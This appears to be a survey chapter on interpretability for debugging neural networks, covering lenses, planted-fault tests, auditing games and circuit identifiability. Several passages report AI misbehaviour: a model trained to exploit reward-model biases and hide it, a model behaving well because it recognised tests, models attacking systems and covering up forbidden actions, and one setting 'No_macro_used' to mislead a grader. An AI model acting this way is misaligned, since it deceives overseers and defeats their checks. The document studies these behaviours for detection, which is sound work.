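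*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, corrects for the difference. For each layer ℓ, its Jacobian lens measures how a small change in the activation *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> at one position *t* affects the final activation at that position and at later positions *t*′, then averages the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

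$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words on the list are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> leaves every vector unchanged.

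Because the lens averages a direction's effects over contexts, it can miss a direction whose effects cancel out. If a direction raises the score of "rugby" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is 1 and the lens detects it. But if it lowers the score by 2 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens misses it, even though the direction changes the score in every context.

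The tuned lens, an older alternative to the Jacobian lens, learns a map for each layer that predicts the model's final output as well as possible. This makes it less useful for debugging, because it tends to show the answer and skip the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens can show those steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the Jacobian lens listed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed words such as "secretly" and "trick".

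Each word has its own direction, so the researchers could test the readings by intervening on the activations. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer, and swapping the directions for "soccer" and "rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

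Some of this success is expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. In a more informative comparison, the researchers split the model's full representation of each concept into a part made from up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically had only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of cases, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. A small part of the representation therefore has most of the influence on what the model can report. The remainder may still matter for processing that the model does not put into words, and the lens would not show a fault there.

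The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. It produces a list of words that someone still has to interpret, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method finds something significant inside models but cautions that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after seeing the results.

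Newer versions reduce the noise. The R-lens uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique Kauffmann and colleagues applied to X-rays, to change how the calculation runs backwards through the network. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, and the Jacobian lens only from layer 14. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, adds two steps. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. It also filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either of the earlier lenses. The result is still one matrix per layer, so an engineer can run it on every token of a long transcript. A natural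 language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

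## Measuring whether explanations help to find and fix faults

An engineer who suspects a fault can look for it without an explanation of the model, by reading through the model's errors, counting them by group, searching the training data, or changing an input and running the model again. In the mug factory, an engineer who spent an hour looking at wrongly rejected mugs would probably notice the green mat. An explanation is worth using only if engineers who have it find more faults, or find them sooner, than engineers who spend the same time on these simpler methods.

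To measure whether explanations help to find and fix faults, researchers need models with known faults, and the easiest way to get them is to plant the faults. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) argued for judging explanations by experiments on their practical benefit, including in debugging. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) proposed a shared collection of faulty models and misleading datasets and warned that existing evaluations might not transfer to real situations.

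### Planted faults in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault and examined them with fifteen kinds of heatmap. To create a shortcut, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, showing that it had learned the shortcut. The heatmaps also revealed the shortcut. Their visual similarity to a reference based on the heatmap for the background alone was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical and random noise scored almost zero.

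Heatmaps were much less useful for the other faults. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. The heatmap for a mislabelled image looked very similar to the one from a network that had learned the same image with the right label, with similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99. They also repeated Adebayo's 2018 check, which resets a network's layers to random values, as a programming mistake might. Guided Backpropagation failed again, as did several related methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Finally, they gave networks images of a kind absent from their training data. The heatmaps often looked normal, although for most methods the ranking of pixels by importance was almost unrelated to the ranking from a suitable network.

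The high scores in the later tests make the success with the shortcut less impressive. Heatmaps of the same image tend to look alike whatever the network has learned, so comparison with a network without the shortcut would have been a harder test than comparison with random noise.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and one of three kinds of heatmap. They rated whether they would recommend selling the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for three of the five conditions. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

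| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Background shortcut | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, the one with a reset layer and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could have seen without a heatmap. Heatmaps ought to help most when a classifier relies on a shortcut, because its predictions can all be right as long as the background fits. Most testers noticed that the shortcut classifier's heatmaps didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was no lower than the sound classifier's.

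Since all the testers saw heatmaps, the study can't show how much worse they would have done without them. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people may rely more on heatmaps when they cannot judge the predictions themselves. For example, a software engineer working on a diagnostic classifier usually can't see that a diagnosis is wrong, though a radiologist often can.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

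In the test with birds and dogs, the researchers knew to look at the background. Adebayo and other colleagues removed this advantage in a 2022 study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They tested heatmaps, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user did not know which shortcut to look for, especially when it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut in models that did not rely on it. An engineer who trusted them would waste time on an unnecessary repair.

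Methods that group a model's errors did somewhat better in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 groups of images, produced by two such methods, and asked them to hypothesize where an object detector fails. The methods gave some benefit over a naive baseline, though people had difficulty forming a hypothesis from a group of images. Fifteen people are too few to say how large the benefit is. Still, the study measured whether people's hypotheses were correct, while Singla and colleagues had only asked practitioners whether they could understand the groups and think of a response.

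### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

More recent experiments plant faults in language models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of a human judge. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Only the three teams that could search the training data found it, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques.

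Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted this game to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with two stages of extra training. It first read invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. It then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, the auditor had to work out that the model knew of these biases in reward models and was exploiting them, not just notice obvious oddities such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

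The researchers used an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because this model did not know about the original game. The agent could talk to the target in every condition, and in some it could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. Earlier work had found that sparse autoencoders led to success only if their own training text included the invented documents, which an auditor of a real model might not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of autoencoder on general text only.

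Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditing agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the explanations for the target's answer, and found the behaviour described as an instance of "known reward model biases".

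Repeated attempts can partly make up for a low success rate. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.87<sup>10</sup>, or 75%. At 3% per run, the chance is 26%. But someone would still have to pick out the correct report from the ten.

Natural language autoencoders raised the success rate of auditors who could search the data from every stage of training, but did not help those who could search only the data from before the second stage. That earlier data contained the invented documents, and auditors limited to it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. They did better than auditors with all the data, who tended to search the later stages because they assumed the fault had arisen there. An engineer with the right data and a good search term may therefore not need an explanation of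 the activations.

Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help auditors in any condition. They had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but auditors did not find a feature for bias in reward models. Natural language autoencoders mainly helped auditors connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found.

The method may not work as well on a model with an unknown fault, because an auditor would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the target model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, as in the paper's general evaluations, produced explanations that mentioned particular biases but never the idea behind them.

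It is also unclear where the information in the winning explanations came from. The verbaliser, the part that writes the explanations, started as a copy of the target, so its weights held some knowledge of the invented study. Given an activation about a chocolate recipe, it might have supplied the link to reward models from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the autoencoder drew out knowledge the target had. Drawing out that knowledge is enough to win the game, because the auditor has to establish what knowledge the target has, but it is weaker evidence that the target was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe.

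The grading may also have affected the results. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditors' reports, using rules that the researchers had changed to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. They tuned the rules on 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then used the same rules for all runs. The change seems reasonable, but it favours tools that read activations. The instructions also told the auditor to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, which revealed that the model was misaligned. Estimating how often the method raises false alarms would require giving the same instructions for a model with no hidden objective. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

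Shone and Dunlap used single neurons for a similar purpose in November 2026. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original and found that this helped an auditor discover behaviours planted during finetuning. The method requires the original model but no trained autoencoder. The planted behaviours included backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, so an engineer who reads ordinary outputs is unlikely to find one by chance.

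### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lost confidence in sparse autoencoders in 2025, after spending much of 2024 improving them. It had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations using a given number of directions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team admitted that it did not know what a better score meant. A perfect reconstruction would be very valuable, but nobody could say what an autoencoder with a small remaining error was good for.

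The team learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. In one test, it trained classifiers to detect harmful requests. One used only a few of an autoencoder's features, and another was an ordinary linear probe on the original activations. The first generally did no better than the probe on unfamiliar kinds of request, though the team had expected it to, because a classifier built from interpretable features should be more robust. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model.

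In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders perform worse than linear probes and steering vectors when a researcher already knows the concept of interest. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nanda still considers autoencoders good at suggesting new hypotheses. The team's examples include the discovery that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. These successes are real, but they are individual cases, and a controlled comparison can give a different result. Sparse autoencoders did not help in the auditing game, where the task was to find an unexpected cause.

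### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team gave up the goal of reaching a near-complete understanding of networks and now works on what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Such a project starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI systems. The researchers then choose a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that should indicate progress on that problem. They first try simple methods such as prompting and probing, and turn to more complicated ones only if those fail.

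The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt describing a test and its activations on a prompt describing a real conversation. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

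The example also shows why a good result on a proxy task needs interpretation. The 8% is informative if subtracting the vector stopped the model from representing its situation as a test, but misleading if the subtraction damaged the model's good behaviour in some other way. The DeepMind team acknowledges this difficulty, which affects any intervention used to show what a model represents. Interpreting the 8% requires knowing what the vector does, so the pragmatic approach still depends on a faithful explanation of one part of the model.

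Critics of the new approach objected that major scientific discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that a demand for early practical results would have stopped most of them. In response, the team allows curiosity-driven work for a limited period, ideally two weeks, and then looks for a task that can confirm the findings. This suits research into a surprising behaviour of a current model better than work on a theory that may take years to produce a prediction.

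Other critics accepted the use of proxy tasks but doubted that they should be run on current models. A future model may recognise an audit and try to defeat it, so a method that works on today's models could fail when it matters most. These critics would rather train a model to present the expected difficulty and test methods on it. The DeepMind team likewise warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a test but miss real deception.

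The team believes complete understanding is remote, partly because of superposition, autoencoder errors, and the way some components take over when an experimenter removes others. Cammarata disputes the first reason and thinks the outlook for understanding whole networks may be far better than he had feared. His evidence so far concerns how readable neurons are. A more direct test of their value for debugging would be whether engineers who read neurons find planted faults that engineers with simpler tools miss. Shone and Dunlap's audits are a start on this.

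### Anthropic turns to tracing causes

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

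Lindsey gives several reasons. Anthropic's models and others have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances influenced its decision. A model's written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Researchers also need to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

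These are reasons Anthropic needs methods for tracing causes, but they are not evidence that the methods work. The auditing game is one of the few controlled tests of whether they do, and its best success rate without training data was 15%. Engineers may do better in a real investigation because they have the incident transcript and usually the training data.

### Whether usefulness can replace faithfulness

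The DeepMind team wants to judge all interpretability research, including attempts at complete understanding, by its results on tasks. One could go further and argue that faithfulness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps engineers find faults.

For finding faults, this argument is largely right. Suppose an explanation suggests possible causes, a share *q* of them are correct, and checking each one takes *c* hours. The engineer then spends about *c*/*q* hours for each cause found. If checking takes two hours and 5% of the suggestions are correct, finding a cause takes about 40 hours. If only 1% of the engineer's unaided guesses are correct, finding one without the explanations takes about 200 hours, so the explanations are valuable even though 95% of their suggestions are wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian is an example, because a search of the training data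 could confirm the suggested cause whether or not the explanations were faithful. The arithmetic is less favourable when each check requires retraining a large model.

The argument is weaker when the explanation itself has to serve as evidence. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a kind of shortcut in code) against its instructions and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. An engineer can see both facts in the code. Natural language autoencoders added an explanation of the motive, that the model was trying to mislead the grader. If the model had instead been confused about what counts as a macro, it would need a different fix. Nanda argues that when a model does something alarming, people need a rigorous case for why it happened before they can respond properly. A false account of the motive would be harmful here, even if the same tool had been useful for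 finding faults.

Usefulness in finding faults is also a poor basis for the claim that a model has none. Let *p* be the probability that a fault exists before an audit, and *s* the probability that the audit finds it if it does. Assume that the audit never reports a fault in a sound model. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+1-p}$$

With *p* = 50% and *s* = 15%, roughly the best rate in the auditing game without training data, the result is 46%, so the engineer has learned almost nothing from the audit. With *s* = 95%, the probability would fall to about 5%.

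Ten audits that find nothing would lower it from 50% to 16% if their chances of missing the fault were independent, but often they won't be. If all ten auditors read a layer where the fault does not show, as happened with the autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through Claude Haiku 3.5, all ten will miss it. The value of *s* also comes from a fault that researchers chose and planted, and nobody knows how well it applies to a fault that arose by accident. Claiming that there is no fault therefore requires either a high detection rate on many different kinds of fault or a faithful explanation that covers everything the model could do in the situations of interest.

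The same problem arises after a repair. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models gave fewer correct answers on a test of that knowledge, so the repair would have counted as a practical success. But Shone and Dunlap looked at the neurons and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

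## Choosing between explanations that pass the same tests

Two different explanations can pass every check an engineer applies. The engineer has to choose between them only if they lead to different repairs. Statisticians call something identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely. Neither the features behind a dataset nor the mechanism inside a network is always identifiable.

### Why data alone cannot fix the axes

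Suppose two hidden factors determine every photograph in a collection: the brightness *z*<sub>1</sub> and the size of the mug *z*<sub>2</sub>. They are independent, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An unknown process *g* turns them into a picture *x* = *g*(*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>). An engineer who has only the pictures wants an encoder with one dimension for each factor. The joint density of the factors is

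$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by an angle θ:

$$u_1=z_1\cos\theta-z_2\sin\theta,\qquad u_2=z_1\sin\theta+z_2\cos\theta$$

Rotation preserves distances, so *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. At 45 degrees, *u*<sub>1</sub> = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and *u*<sub>2</sub> = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2, so each mixes brightness and size equally. A process that starts from *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, rotates them back and applies *g* produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. So no number of pictures can show whether the real factors are brightness and size or the two mixtures.

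Unequal variances don't help. A plain rotation would then make the new coordinates correlated, but dividing each factor by its standard deviation, rotating, and multiplying the standard deviations back in keeps them uncorrelated.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is not special to Gaussians. A disentangled representation is one in which each factor has its own dimension or dimensions. Their theorem assumes two or more independent factors, with density *p*(*z*) = ∏<sub>*i*</sub> *p*(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>). There are then infinitely many one-to-one maps *f* such that *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, and

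$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Changing any one factor in *z* changes every coordinate of *f*(*z*). One way to build such a map is to stretch each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. The pictures fit *z* and *f*(*z*) equally well, but an encoder that separates the factors *z* must mix up the factors *f*(*z*).

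The theorem allows any process *g* and assumes that the engineer sees only separate, unlabelled pictures. Stronger assumptions can make the factors recoverable. For example, independent component analysis can recover them if *g* only adds them together in fixed proportions and they are not Gaussian. Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure a method can exploit, but want researchers to state which structure they rely on.

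They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets with known factors. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting values. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that settings chosen on one labelled dataset and used on another beat randomly chosen settings only 59.3% of the time. So an engineer without labels could not tell a good training run from a bad one.

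### What extra information adds

Labels are the most direct remedy. If someone measures the brightness of some of the photographs, the engineer can look for the axis that tracks those measurements. But some factors are hard to label. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) points out that it is easier to collect pictures of different people wearing the same glasses than to define labels for styles of glasses. It also considers rankings, in which a person decides which of two pictures has more of some factor.

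Pairs of pictures can distinguish the real axes from rotated ones because real changes usually affect only a few factors. Suppose a camera photographs the same mug twice in different light, and (*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>) goes from (1, 2) to (3, 2). Only *z*<sub>1</sub> changes on the real axes. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates change, with (*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>) going from (−0.71, 2.12) to (0.71, 3.54). An encoder that has to keep one coordinate fixed in such pairs cannot use the rotated axes.

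Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved a general version in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). The engineer needs to know how many factors changed in each pair, but not which ones. The factors must be independent with the same continuous distribution, *g* must be smooth and reversible, the data must be unlimited, and the choice of shared factors must vary enough to single out each factor. Every model that fits the pairs then recovers the true factors, but not their order or individual scales. These conditions rarely hold exactly, but in experiments on five datasets the method worked reliably even when it had to estimate the number of changed factors.

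Changes over time can also help. Suppose brightness flickers, with a correlation of 0.1 from one video frame to the next, while the mug's apparent size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9. On the real axes, neither coordinate predicts the other in the next frame. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate's correlation with the other in the next frame is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, which rules those axes out. This would not work if both factors changed at the same rate.

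To choose between explanations, sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that few features are active at once. This assumption evidently isn't enough to single out one explanation, since training runs that differ only in their starting values produce many different features.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

An engineer can get more evidence from a trained network than from a set of pictures, because the engineer can read and change the network's activations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this evidence rules out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations.

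They tried the two usual strategies. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that performs the task by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 were perfectly accurate. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found 45,543 descriptions, or about 536 per circuit. The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and use interchange interventions to test which neurons carry its intermediate values. They tried only two formulas for XOR, and both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their intermediate values to neurons.

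When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

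These totals overstate the disagreement, because some of the explanations are nearly the same. In one network, the formulas "(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)" and "not ((*A* and *B*) or not (*A* or *B*))" both passed. The same two neurons can hold the intermediate values of both formulas, since each value in one is the negation of a value in the other. No repair would depend on which formula is chosen. Other pairs differ in a single gate, and only for a combination of inputs to that gate that never occurs in normal use. But some explanations place the value "*A* or *B*" in different neurons, which matters to anyone who wants to remove that value.

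Méloux and colleagues conclude that current interpretability criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. They leave open whether this is a problem and whether uniqueness is achievable. They note that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

The problem also appears in real language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences like the one about John giving milk to Mary, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both always scored the right name above the wrong one. They shared only 96 connections, though this is about twice the overlap expected between random sets of those sizes. However, the search adjusts which of some 32,000 connections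 to keep until the kept ones perform the task, so a circuit it finds may work by itself without being what the full network relies on.

### When the surviving explanations predict the same things

One response is that an explanation need not be unique, as long as all the explanations that pass the tests predict the same results of interventions. This is true of the two XOR formulas that differ only by negation. Whether it is true of circuits in language models is an empirical question, and the evidence from two 2026 studies is mixed.

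In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of words from five Pythia models, using rare words in some runs and common words in others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa, so an engineer could have used any of them. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in most of the word-frequency groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

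Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method rather than the wording. He searched GPT-2 Small for circuits for the task with the two names, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, such as the type of ablation and the measure of success. Fewer than half produced a circuit. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about where the model performs the task. About 48% of the statements named the early layers and 44% the late ones. Agreement between the circuits' behavior was also barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement.

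The difference in design may explain much of the conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, but Mahale changed the type of ablation, and with it what was being tested. Zeroing a component shows what the network does without it, while copying in a value from another input shows what information the component carries. Some of Mahale's contradictory statements may therefore be answers to different questions. His study also covers only one model and one task. Even so, an engineer can't assume that explanations that pass the same tests are interchangeable, and should compare their predictions for the specific intervention the repair would make.

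### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, but which theory is simplest depends on the language used to state it. XOR takes one step in a language that has a gate for it, and several in a language with only "and", "or" and "not". Likewise, "the output depends on *u*<sub>1</sub>" is simpler than "the output depends on brightness minus size" only for someone who has already adopted the rotated axes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that changing the level of abstraction produces different interpretations.

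Two explanations can be equally simple even when we agree on a language for describing them. In their work on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues describe a network that copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only *A* gives the right output for every input, and so does one with only *B*. Since *A* and *B* play identical roles, no measure of simplicity could favour one circuit over the other.

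The two shorter explanations, which each mention only one neuron, are wrong. If an engineer sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that mentions only *B* predicts 0. The longer explanation, which includes both neurons, correctly predicts 1. It is sensible to test the simplest explanation first, but in a network with redundant parts, the shortest explanation is likely to leave some of them out.

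### Letting the purpose decide

Another response is to choose between explanations according to their purpose. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this with constructive empiricism, the view in philosophy of science that one can accept a theory because it predicts observations correctly, without believing its claims about what can't be observed. On this view, an engineer may use a sparse autoencoder's features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

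Knowing what an explanation will be used for removes many disputes. If an engineer only wants to flag photographs for a second look, either of two equally accurate explanations will do. But if the engineer wants to make a repair and the explanations imply different repairs, knowing the purpose only helps identify which disagreement matters, not which explanation is right.

Some purposes also require analysts to agree. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale argues that such a document is worth little if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would file a contradictory one. He proposes accepting this kind of evidence only if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of all defensible analyses. In his study that share was 41%, below the 80% required by his most lenient standard.

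### Adding a test on which the explanations disagree

A further intervention can rule out an explanation that passed earlier tests. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small Qwen model two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 of its neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This could be because the selected neurons hold the answer or, equally, because they supply a constant signal that the model needs for every question.

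The two explanations predict different results when the neurons receive their activations from a different question. If the neurons hold the answer, the lead should shrink or reverse. Yavuz found almost no change. The activations were nearly the same for every question, which supports the explanation that the neurons carry a constant signal. Editing these neurons to correct one wrong capital would probably have failed and might have damaged the other answers.

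Sometimes a stricter test shows that both explanations are right. In a second study, Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as one whose answer is the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of a group of 12 neurons from the question about the film's main character often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Across three models, copying the whole group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, copying either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to reverse it. An accurate explanation of those 17 cases has to mention both subsets, so no further test will identify one of them as the only correct answer.

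Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but it is hard to know which tests to add. Interchange interventions would separate the explanations of the network that copies *X*, but in the XOR network, 159 placements still fit perfectly under them.

### Models with meanings fixed in advance

Defenders of inherently interpretable models would avoid choosing between explanations by building networks whose parts have set meanings. For example, a concept bottleneck model could sort mugs using only two values, one for "broken rim" and one for "cracked handle". Training it requires labels for these concepts, and this extra information fixes the axes.

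*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explaining an ordinary network after training has a deeper flaw. Many networks with different internals perform equally well, so even a perfectly faithful explanation describes an arbitrary one of them. The paper proposes restricting which of these networks training can produce. This argument is only partly persuasive for debugging, because an engineer has to repair the network in use, however arbitrary it is. It matters more when the factory retrains its classifier, because a repair aimed at dimension 98 may then have no effect.

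Fixed meanings are also less reliable than they seem. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers often constrain only part of a network. Some language models compute a weighted sum of vectors, one per word, and people read each weight as the importance of its word. But an unconstrained network produces those vectors and can mix information from several words into each one, so a large weight on "good" may reflect "not". Other models answer a question by running named modules, such as one that filters and one that finds the largest number, but each module is an ordinary network with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

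A concept bottleneck could fail in the same way. Suppose its "broken rim" value for a sound mug is 0.05 on a bare table and 0.10 on the green mat. Anyone reading the values would take both as "no". But if the final step rejects every mug above 0.08, it rejects sound mugs on the mat, and the only explanation available is a broken rim. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would prevent this but would also discard real differences in the model's confidence.

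Madsen and colleagues also note that many companies lack the expertise to build such models and rely on ready-made ones. An engineer who has downloaded a pretrained encoder is in the same position and still has to choose between explanations of it.

### Two explanations and two repairs

Suppose nobody knows yet why the mug classifier rejects undamaged mugs. All 50 of last month's errors came from photographs taken at the repair bench, which has a green mat and a yellow lamp. One engineer thinks the classifier is responding to the mat and wants a different mat. Another thinks it is responding to the lamp and wants a white bulb. Both explanations fit all 50 errors, and each involves a single cause, so neither is simpler. The goal of stopping the errors doesn't favour either one.

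The explanations predict different results for photographs with only one of the two cues, and nobody has taken any. The engineers can photograph 20 undamaged mugs on the mat in white light, and the same mugs on a bare table under the yellow lamp. They should also consider that either cue alone may be enough, or that the classifier may need both.

| What the classifier responds to | Mat, white light | Bare table, yellow lamp | Repair that works |
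|---|---|---|---|
| The mat | Rejects | Accepts | Replace the mat |
| The lamp | Accepts | Rejects | Replace the bulb |
| Either one | Rejects | Rejects | Replace both |
| Only both together | Accepts | Accepts | Replace either |

The third row is the most harmful to overlook, because the errors would continue whichever engineer won the argument, and the failed repair would seem to prove the other right. Real results will be rates, such as 18 rejections out of 20, and a mixed result like 9 out of 20 would suggest that something else about the mugs or the photographs matters too.

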